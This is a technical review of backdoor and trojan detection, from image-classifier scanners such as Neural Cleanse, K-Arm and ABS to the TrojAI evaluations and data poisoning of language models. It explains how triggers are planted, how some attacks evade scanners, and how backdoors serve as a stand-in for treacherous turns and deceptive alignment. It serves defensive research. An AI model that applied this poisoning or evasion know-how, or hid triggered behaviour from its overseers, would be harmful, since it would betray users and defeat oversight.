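# Backdoor and Trojan Detection Methods: From Image Classifiers to Large Language Models

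## Backdoors, and what a model scanner has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing by someone who doesn't know the trigger will almost never reveal the backdoor. The problem has grown because few organizations train a model from scratch. They download, buy, or adapt one that somebody else trained on more data than anyone could read. Since about 2018 researchers have built scanners, which are programs that take a finished model and estimate whether it contains a backdoor. They designed most of the early scanners for small image classifiers, and it is far from obvious that the same ideas work on language models that write free text.

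### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. Much of the later literature starts from an example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The victim sends a neural network's design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained weights it gets back if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. The dishonest trainer takes pictures of American stop signs, pastes a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and mixes these copies into a larger set of honest data. Because training reduces error on both kinds of image, the network learns to read ordinary traffic signs correctly and to classify stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits.

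The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so it would have passed the victim's test. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. But when the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a victim who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

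Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign networks that fired only when the trigger was in the picture, so the backdoor had left a trace that someone could look for. They found that a backdoor can survive retraining, too. After they retrained the last layers of a backdoored network, originally trained on American signs, on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The same trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

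The method is much the same for text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes). The models learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough at every model size they tried, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

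What the model outputs once triggered is the target: the label "speed limit" in the first case, gibberish in the second. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that yield the target}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

The 90.3% above is an attack success rate. Experimenters can measure this for a classifier by counting labels, but for generated text they have to decide which outputs count as successes. For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, and treated a rise of more than 50 over untriggered output as success. In the poisoned models, perplexity rose by more than 200. For a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, they counted the outputs that switched. For a third, which made a chatbot comply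 with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, they had another language model judge the answers.

The models mostly ignored phrases that were similar to the trigger but not identical. This makes the trigger harder for a scanner to find, because a search that comes close to the right phrase may get no sign that it is close.

### What the scanner may use

Which scanners a user can run depends first on whether they have access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. With the weights, a scanner can compute how small changes to the input would change the output, and use this to search for a possible trigger. A user who can reach the model only through a company's interface sees just the input and output text. Some checks still work there, but they tend to examine single inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one such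 check, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model to reason step by step and flags an answer that the reasoning does not support.

With a few dozen clean images, a scanner can also check whether one candidate pattern pushes many different pictures to the same label. Only the attacker has triggered inputs. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest on small image networks in which participants could use the datasets behind the networks but received no images containing a trigger.

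A scanner may also have reference models, which are models of the same kind that the user already knows to be clean or backdoored. With enough of them, the user can train a classifier that takes an entire neural network as input. The contest organizers trained 3,000 networks for their detection track, a third of them for participants to learn from. Someone who downloads a large language model doesn't get a thousand labeled models of the same kind with it.

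The last question is whether the user knows the backdoor's target. This hardly matters for a classifier with ten classes, since a scanner can try all ten. But a language model's target may be any text, or a way of answering, so a scanner can't try every possibility. A scanner that needs the target as input can only check for one its user already suspects.

Most scanners use either trigger inversion or weight analysis. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a planted trigger by searching for an input pattern that forces a target output. The scanner reports a backdoor if the pattern it finds is suspiciously small or reliable, as Neural Cleanse did for image classifiers in 2019. Weight analysis judges a model from statistics of its parameters, without running it on any input. Usually a separate classifier learns from reference models which statistics are associated with a backdoor.

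### Three jobs called detection

Papers use "detection" to mean deciding whether a model has a backdoor, spotting a triggered input while the model is running, or recovering the trigger itself. Readers who do not check which meaning a paper uses can badly misjudge its result. In the contest's 2023 "Trojan Detection Track," for example, participants received a language model containing thousands of trojans and had to find the triggers, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023). Because they knew from the start that the model was backdoored, a high score is no evidence that a method can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

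Success at detecting backdoored networks also does not carry over to reconstructing their triggers. Mazeika and colleagues report that in the 2022 contest, which kept the tasks in separate tracks, the winners told backdoored networks from clean ones almost perfectly, but the best reconstruction of a trigger's position and shape had an overlap score of only 28.4%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls scanning a model "static" detection and watching its inputs "dynamic" detection. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor so well that no efficient procedure can tell the model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a runtime defense, which averages the model's output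 over small random changes to the input and works if the model is smooth enough.

ARC modeled the runtime problem as a game. An attacker picks a clean function $f$, and then a trigger $x^\ast$ is drawn at random. The attacker next picks a backdoored function $f^\ast$ that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^\ast$ with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of this kind. For a neural network, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters.

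The defender's winning strategy is to train several fresh models on samples of the suspect model's behavior, combine their answers by vote, and flag the input if the result differs from the suspect model's answer. This works because a modest sample will probably miss the trigger, so the fresh models don't learn the backdoor. But if the defender has to finish in a realistic amount of time, an attacker can, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, build a backdoor that the defender detects barely more often than by guessing. These worst-case results rule out a scanner that always works, but they do not show that a backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned documents is hard to find.

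### Scoring a detector

The usual metric for how well a detector identifies backdoored models is ROC-AUC (also written AUROC). It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean models the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model has the higher score in ten of these pairs. In the other two, the clean model at 0.7 scores higher than the backdoored models at 0.6 and 0.4. The ROC-AUC is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83.

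ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is both its attraction and its weakness. TrojAI, the largest testing program in the field, began with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being backdoored incurs a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% incurs 6.9, although both misclassify the model. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and learned to clip them to avoid the worst penalties. TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

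Someone scanning a real model has to decide whether to flag it, and ROC-AUC does not provide a threshold for that decision. It also does not reflect how rare backdoors are. Roughly half the models in TrojAI's test collections were backdoored. If only 100 models in a library of 100,000 were backdoored, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean models would raise 5,085 alarms, of which only 90 would be correct. The true proportion of backdoored models may be even lower. When the TrojAI teams tried their methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

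### TrojAI

TrojAI is a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA called for proposals in May 2019, according to its summary, *TrojAI*, and work began in 2020. A second phase from 2022 added more kinds of models and the task of removing backdoors. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the tests, and its *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from June 2020 to December 2024. The evaluators produced 19,264 models over those years.

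In each round, NIST published a set of training models labeled as clean or backdoored and kept the test models on its own machines. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs, NIST ran them without internet access, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. NIST withheld the test models so that people couldn't study them by hand, because it wanted to test what software could do alone. Each team could submit about every twelve hours, so it could still improve its score by trial and error. For most rounds, NIST therefore kept back a third set of models, the holdout, to measure how far teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

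The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones moved to text classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and in April 2024 to language models that write text, which NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes as fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2. The evidence got thinner along the way:

| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
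|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

This was partly deliberate, since the organizers wanted detectors that work with few reference models. But a test set of twelve models is very small. If six are backdoored, the ROC-AUC is computed from only 36 pairs of backdoored and clean models, and one badly misranked model can shift it by as much as 0.17.

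The way the evaluators built their models also affected how hard the problem was. Where they could, they trained each model from a fresh random start, so that even clean models differed widely in their weights. This cost too much for the language models, so they fine-tuned existing ones instead. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this makes weight analysis considerably easier, because a scanner can subtract the original model's weights and inspect the difference. Models in the first language-model round could also reveal their triggers. One that had learned the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it as soon as it saw the word "mercury". In later models the evaluators kept fixed trigger phrases but made the target a change in the kind of answer, such as a correct reply that turns into an advertisement for an invented product.

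The test models were also better made than models in the wild. A poorly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can cause a scanner to report a backdoor that isn't there, and such false alarms were a problem throughout the program. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate as they could, and as resistant as was reasonable to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a model without relying on a backdoor. The triggers also mostly worked. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, program manager Kristopher Reese estimated attack success rates of 90–95% for some of the models. Good results under these conditions don't show that a scanner would work on a poorly trained model with an unreliable backdoor.

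### A stand-in for a model that turns

Intelligence agencies worry about saboteurs, while AI safety researchers took up backdoors as a way to test methods for finding hidden functionality in models. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out this reason early, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They treated backdoors as one kind of hidden functionality, alongside abilities that a model acquires without its developers noticing. They proposed contests in which researchers play both attacker and auditor, and suggested planting hidden functions on purpose to check whether detection methods find them. Planted backdoors make this check possible because whoever plants them knows exactly what is there, which nobody knows for a model that is deceptive of its own accord.

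Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that trojans "provide a microcosm for studying treacherous turns". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for when an AI system cooperates while people can still stop it, then turns on them once they cannot. The idea has since shaped experiments, including work on sleeper agents, which are language models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears and then behave badly.

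ARC compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model performs well in training only because it has worked out that it is in training. Such a model resembles a backdoored one whose trigger is any clue that training is over. The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produced the behavior. ARC acknowledges that this undermines its best defense, which is to train fresh models on the suspect model's behavior. That defense works when the trigger is chosen at random, but a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about its situation, and a fresh model might become deceptive for the same reasons.

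TrojAI's evaluators tried to produce a treacherous turn on a small scale through ordinary training. They trained game-playing agents in simple worlds that contained a signal representing an observer, with rewards that favored misbehaving once the observer was gone. No agent developed a treacherous turn this way in the environments they explored, but the evaluators easily planted one by poisoning the training data.

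## Reconstructing a trigger from an image classifier

A backdoored classifier gives almost any image the same label once a small trigger is added. Clean classifiers rarely have such a shortcut. Getting one to label every traffic sign "speed limit" would normally require painting over a large part of each picture. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors, and most later trigger inversion methods for images are variations on it. *Neural Cleanse* requires the model's weights and some correctly labeled clean images.

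### The smallest patch for each label

In Neural Cleanse a candidate trigger consists of a pattern and a mask. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a color for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original picture $x$ at that point. The stamped picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

The picture stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and only the pattern shows where the mask is 1. A real sticker's mask contains only zeros and ones, but Neural Cleanse allows values in between so that the search can adjust the mask gradually by following the gradient, which gives the direction of change that helps most.

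The scanner picks a label $y_t$, treats it as the possible target, and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the label $y_t$. The sum of the mask's values, $|m|$, measures the size of the patch. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between making the patch effective and keeping it small. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the classifier assigned $y_t$ to more than 99% of the clean images once the patch was applied.

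The scanner repeats this for every label and is left with one mask size per label. If a label really is the target of a backdoor, the planted trigger itself would do the job, so a successful search should return something no larger. The remaining question is how small is suspicious, and the answer has to come from the other labels of the same model. The scanner takes the median of the mask sizes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and computes how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

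$$\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The scanner flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search returns masks of size 92, 88, 101, 95, 97, 90, 104, 93, 99 and 18. The median is 94. The distances from it are 2, 6, 7, 1, 3, 4, 10, 1, 5 and 76, and their median is 4.5, or 6.67 after scaling. The last label therefore has an anomaly index of 76/6.67, about 11.4, and the scanner reports a backdoor with that label as its target. The last label would stand out less under an ordinary mean and standard deviation, because its small mask lowers the mean to 87.7 and raises the standard deviation to about 24, leaving it only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

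The outlier test depends on most labels being clean. If five of the ten labels had masks of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and the other five had masks of 92, 95, 97, 99 and 101, the median would be 57 and the scaled MAD about 56, so none of the small masks would have an index above 0.7. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw this problem in a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels. The test became unreliable when they planted separate backdoors for more than eight labels, even though the search still reconstructed every trigger and every infected label had a smaller mask than any clean one. Someone looking at the reconstructed patches would have noticed the backdoors.

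### From six models to the TrojAI rounds

The original experiments covered six backdoored models. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted four of the backdoors themselves, in classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. Their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two models were face classifiers from an earlier attack paper, with triggers that covered 7% of the picture. All six backdoored models had a label with an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart stayed below 2.

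The scanner was less precise in identifying the target label. In a face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. A threshold of 2 is loose for so many labels. If the mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 would fall that far below the median by chance, although none did in the clean version of this model.

For the white squares, the reconstructions appeared in the correct corner and roughly resembled the planted triggers. The digit classifier's trigger covered 16 pixels, and the reconstructed mask had a size of 12. In the two models from the earlier paper, the reconstructed triggers were much smaller than the planted ones (311 and 574, compared with about 3,500) and sat in a different part of the picture, but they still made the models predict the target class. When Wang, Yao and colleagues used one of these reconstructions to choose which neurons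 to remove, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The scanner had correctly detected a backdoor but recovered an unintended trigger, which is one that activates the backdoor although nobody planted it.

TrojAI tested trigger inversion on far more models. Reese and colleagues give these ROC-AUC scores for the inversion methods of teams led by Purdue University, the research institute SRI International, and Indiana University Bloomington:

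| Image classification round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

Purdue's scores of 0.90 to 0.92 are good, and they stayed steady as the rounds got harder. The original Neural Cleanse could not have reached them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that it ran out of time on the test server in each of the first four rounds. When they let it finish on the first round's training models, its ROC-AUC was 0.73. Purdue's scores are therefore evidence for trigger inversion with substantial improvements to the original method.

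### What the search takes for granted

Neural Cleanse relies on conditions that early image classifiers met. The input is continuous, so the gradient can guide the search through small changes to pixel values. There are few enough labels to try one by one. The trigger is small, stays the same every time, and works on any input. Versions for text need a way around the first condition, because words can't be changed by small amounts.

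Even with pixels, following the gradient does not always lead to the trigger. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum, a candidate that no small change improves, and miss the kind of patch backdoor it was designed to find. An attacker can also deliberately make the search harder with GRASP, the Indiana team's method for planting a backdoor so that the gradients around its trigger are reshaped. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evades gradient-based inversion without weakening the attack.

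Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the size condition by enlarging the trigger. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, they could detect a white square up to 14 by 14, about a fifth of the picture. Beyond that size, the target's mask was no smaller than the masks of clean labels. The limit was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the face classifier with 1,283 labels. They attribute the difference to how much of a picture must change before the classifier assigns it a clean label, which tends to be more when there are many labels. More labels therefore tend to make larger triggers detectable, but they also slow the scan.

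### Too many labels to try

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the face classifier, or 5.2 hours for the whole model. For the largest models in the paper, a full scan could take 17 days. To shorten the scan, Wang, Yao and colleagues stopped each search after a few steps and kept the 100 labels with the smallest masks. They finished the search only for these and for another 100 random labels, which they needed to estimate the MAD. This cut the time for the face classifier to 1.3 hours.

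Much of the scanning time goes to searching for backdoors that work only on one class of input, such as a sticker that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but does nothing to other signs. The scanner has to try every pair of source and target labels to find one. A model with $N$ labels has $N(N-1)$ such pairs, which is 506 for 23 labels and 999,000 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-label TrojAI model in 15 hours.

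Dropping labels early can discard the true target, because its mask isn't always the smallest at first. In one backdoored TrojAI model with 14 labels, the target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so the shortcut eliminated the target. Shen and colleagues tracked 400 backdoored models through the search and found that the target had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of them after the opening steps, but in about 90% by the end.

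The K-Arm scanner treats trigger reconstruction as a scheduling problem. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label, or pair of labels, is an arm. K-Arm first gives every arm two short rounds of optimization. It then optimizes one arm at a time, usually the one whose mask is already small or has been shrinking fastest. In 30% of rounds it picks an arm at random, so that it can return to targets with poor early results. At the end it compares the smallest mask with a fixed size, 300 for TrojAI models, instead of running an outlier test.

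A screening step makes K-Arm faster still. Training on poisoned data makes a model associate the target label with pictures of many other classes, so that label tends to get a fairly high score even on clean pictures. K-Arm drops labels that don't show this pattern, which left about 20 of 1,000 labels to search on ImageNet models. On the second TrojAI round, screening cut the average scan from 1,957 seconds to 141 with almost no loss of accuracy.

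An attacker can also try to evade the screening. When Shen and colleagues trained small image classifiers to keep the target class's score low on clean pictures, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 70%. The models' ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4%, so a user with a good benchmark might have rejected them anyway.

Scanning takes even longer for object detectors. A detector draws boxes around the things it finds and labels each box, so the scanner has to search over boxes as well as pairs of labels. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours per model when the TrojAI time limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrows the search by first pushing all the boxes toward the target label, then, after a few steps, keeping only those that respond. It finishes in a few hundred seconds, and on 594 models its average accuracy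 was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

ODSCAN also has to reconstruct the trigger's shape precisely. Some attackers train an object detector to ignore patches that resemble the trigger, so the best reconstruction may work only 50–70% of the time. Clean detectors often have patches that work more than half the time too, so ODSCAN uses the model's confidence in each box as well as the success rate. It also searches only for polygons, the shapes the TrojAI evaluators used, so part of its performance comes from correctly guessing what the trigger looks like.

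### Triggers that nobody planted

A faster search does not help if the small patch it finds was not planted as a trigger. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean, publicly available ImageNet model. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of a picture made the model classify 78% of its hummingbird pictures as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak, features the model had learned to associate with juncos. Such a pattern is called a natural trojan. *Pick your Poison* describes another from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the clean label "airplane" looked like an actual airplane.

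Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had a natural trojan that was hard to tell from a planted trigger. The images in that round showed invented traffic signs, and in one clean model, two classes were blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. A scanner could make the model classify one sign as the other by stamping on a rough copy of the other sign's symbol, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that starts from suspicious neurons, reported a backdoor.

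The planted polygons in that round covered anywhere from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a stricter size limit would miss the larger ones. But when Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. False alarms are more likely when a scanner has few clean images, because it is easy to find a patch that happens to work on a small set. In the fourth round, scanners had only two to five images per class.

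Ex-Ray is an add-on that takes a trigger from another scanner and judges whether it is natural. In the bird example, it would first look inside the network for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. If the neurons' values on a junco picture replace those on a hummingbird picture, the model should answer "junco", and the reverse swap should make it answer "hummingbird". Ex-Ray then does the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the candidate trigger. This gives two sets of weights between 0 and 1 on the neurons, $M_1$ for the difference between the classes and $M_2$ for the effect of the trigger. Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural if

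$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \cdot \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In words, the trigger is natural if it mostly works through the features that distinguish the two birds anyway. When the two sets overlap too little to pass, Ex-Ray also checks whether each can do the other's job.

The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can turn a hummingbird into a junco by hiding hummingbird features, without adding junco features. A one-way comparison can miss this and misclassify a natural trojan as a planted one.

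The results show what the extra check costs. For the polygon triggers in the second round's training set, Liu and colleagues report:

| | Backdoored models caught (of 276) | False alarms (of 552 clean models) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 | 218 | 71.0% |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 198 | 19 | 88.3% |

False alarms almost vanish, but missed backdoors rise from 22 to 78. Across all the sets of models tested, Ex-Ray removed 78–100% of false alarms and increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. Someone screening a large library where nearly every model is clean would probably accept that trade-off, but someone checking a single model for a military system might not.

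K-Arm has a check that takes less computation, based on the observation that similar classes are easy to confuse in either direction. If a small patch makes a model classify hummingbirds as juncos, an equally small one will probably make it classify juncos as hummingbirds. A planted trigger usually works in one direction only. K-Arm therefore searches both ways for each pair of classes and favors pairs where one direction needs a much smaller trigger than the other. This raised its ROC-AUC on the second round from 0.76 to 0.89. The scheduling had already brought a larger gain. On average over the second to fourth rounds, Neural Cleanse classified 57% of the models correctly, K-Arm without the two-way check 79%, and K-Arm with it 89%. Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive search also spends a lot of computation on the clean labels, and so finds many small natural trojans.

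According to Liu and colleagues, natural trojans caused so much trouble in TrojAI's second round that the organizers began training the models against adversarial examples in the third.

Researchers also disagree about whether a natural trojan should count as a false alarm. Liu and colleagues argue that it should, since any model that separates two similar birds will have one and its maker has done nothing wrong. But Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a natural trojan just as well as a planted one. Ex-Ray is useful for deciding whether somebody sabotaged a model, but a user who wants to know whether the model is safe near an adversary should keep the alarms that Ex-Ray discards. An attacker might also evade Ex-Ray by planting a trigger made of the target's own features, such as a junco's beak, which Ex-Ray would probably classify as natural.

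### Triggers that change the whole picture

Some triggers alter nearly every pixel, and the changes differ from image to image. An attacker can use an Instagram-style photo filter, a slight warping of the image, or a change of artistic style. A search for a small fixed patch may therefore find nothing, or may find a patch unrelated to the backdoor.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for regularity inside the network instead. A trigger that works on any picture must produce some internal signal that overrides everything else the network has noticed. When they plotted the activations of backdoored models, those for triggered pictures lay close to a flat surface, because the neurons most involved in the backdoor took nearly the same values whatever the picture showed. Their scanner, FeatureRE, uses a small neural network $F$ to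 transform whole pictures, and searches for a transformation that produces such a signal:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ B((1-m)\cdot a + m\cdot t)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the set of activations at a late layer for a clean picture, and $B$ is the rest of the classifier after that layer. The mask $m$ now selects neurons instead of pixels, and $t$ is the average value of those neurons on transformed pictures. The search must also keep the transformed pictures close to the originals, the mask small, and the selected neurons nearly constant. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the signal sends more than 80% of pictures to the target. Its average detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included filters and warping as well as patches. But it searches every pair of source and target labels, so it again requires a lot of computation.

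The same group went on to propose a more general description of a trigger in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023). A photo filter isn't a patch on the pixels, but it may be a patch in some other representation of the picture. If $\phi$ converts a picture into that representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the triggered picture is

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

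When $\phi$ is the identity, this is the Neural Cleanse formula with $t$ as the pattern. UNICORN learns $\phi$ and its inverse with two neural networks while it searches for the mask and the pattern. On backdoored models with eight kinds of trigger, the triggers it reconstructed had an average attack success rate of 95.6%.

A scanner must also find no trigger in a clean model, which that figure does not measure. This becomes harder as the search gets more freedom, because a flexible enough transformation could make any picture look like the target. Wang, Mei and colleagues say that without further limits, the search returns general transformations unrelated to the planted backdoor. They therefore require the reconstructed trigger to work through a small share of the network's activations, by default 10%, and to keep working when the remaining activations come from a different picture.

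### Can people recognize the result?

A reconstruction is more useful if a person can tell from it what the trigger is. A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested this on an ImageNet classifier with 16 planted backdoors (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji or a clownfish. Four were styles, which gave the whole picture a texture like jaguar fur or wood grain. The other eight were ordinary objects that might appear in a photograph, such as a fork or a donut, and the organizers kept four of these secret.

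For each of the 12 known triggers, contestants produced ten images or captions meant to reveal it. A hundred crowdworkers then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the organizers' earlier tests, people using the best single method had chosen correctly 49% of the time. One entry beat that rate with an image generator trained to produce patches that make the classifier output the target class, with a penalty for patches that look like the target itself. The penalty addresses the airplane problem by discouraging the generator from drawing a bullfrog when the target class is "bullfrog".

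Two of the five entries that tried to name the secret triggers identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two, TextCAVs, measured how strongly each word in a long list of concepts pushed the model toward the target, then subtracted the same measurement taken on a clean ImageNet model. It did this without reconstructing an image. The method works well when a clean model for the same task is available, but a user who downloads an unusual classifier may not have one.

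Several methods in the competition and the earlier tests helped people recognize the patches and everyday objects used as triggers, but Casper and colleagues write that style triggers "remain elusive". The style triggers worked on 82–100% of pictures, compared with only 31–43% for the known object triggers, which people could identify, so weak backdoors don't explain the difficulty. They suggest that current tools may be bad at showing a style, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognize one. The contestants also knew that the model was backdoored, so their successes don't show how often the same tools would produce a convincing fork or clownfish from a clean model.

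## Looking for a backdoor in neurons and weights

A search over pixels can find the wrong pattern even when the model has a backdoor. *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) tested Neural Cleanse on a classifier of small images that had been backdoored to answer "airplane" when it saw a yellow rectangle. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse reconstructed something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like an airplane's wing the other 40%. Both patterns forced the answer "airplane", so the model's outputs gave no reason to prefer the rectangle. Other scanners therefore examine the network's internals, where training has stored the backdoor. Some change the activations of individual neurons, and others use only the weights.

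### Stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) is named after the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and observing the effect. It requires the model's weights and at least one clean picture per label, and it assumes that exciting a single neuron is enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner runs a clean picture through the network and records every neuron's activation. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in its layer at their recorded values, and reruns the later layers with that neuron set to a range of values. In an example from the paper, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. Raising it to about 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the network's answer.

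A single image can reveal the backdoor because a trigger has to work on any image. In a clean model, the label "car" occupies a limited region of activation values, since the model needs a combination of car features to output it. A backdoor adds a region that extends across the whole space, where the compromised neuron's activation is near 70 and the model outputs "car" whatever values the other neurons have.

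Some ordinary neurons also raise a label's score, so the scanner has to rank them. For each neuron $n$ and label $i$ it computes

$$\text{lift}_i(n) = \min_{x}\ \Big[\max_{v}\, Z_i(x;\ n = v) - Z_i(x)\Big]$$

Here $Z_i(x)$ is the score of label $i$ on picture $x$, and $v$ runs over the values tried for the neuron. The minimum covers all pictures that don't belong to label $i$, because a planted trigger should work on each of them. The neuron's rank depends on its largest lift minus its second largest. This filters out neurons that represent a feature shared by several labels, since they raise the scores of all those labels together.

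For each of the ten top-ranked neurons, the scanner then uses gradients to build a small patch that excites the neuron while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. This is easier with a compromised neuron. It usually fails with an ordinary one, because neighboring neurons respond to the same parts of the picture and any patch that excites the neuron changes their activations too. The scanner tests the patch on pictures that weren't used to build it, and reports a backdoor if the patch makes the model switch an unusually large share of them to the same label.

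Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. Nearly all the patches it built for backdoored models worked on at least 90% of pictures, and all of them worked on at least 77%. ABS also handled backdoors triggered by photo filters, by searching for a simple transformation of the picture instead of a patch. On a face classifier with 2,622 labels, it finished in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse was still running after 96 hours.

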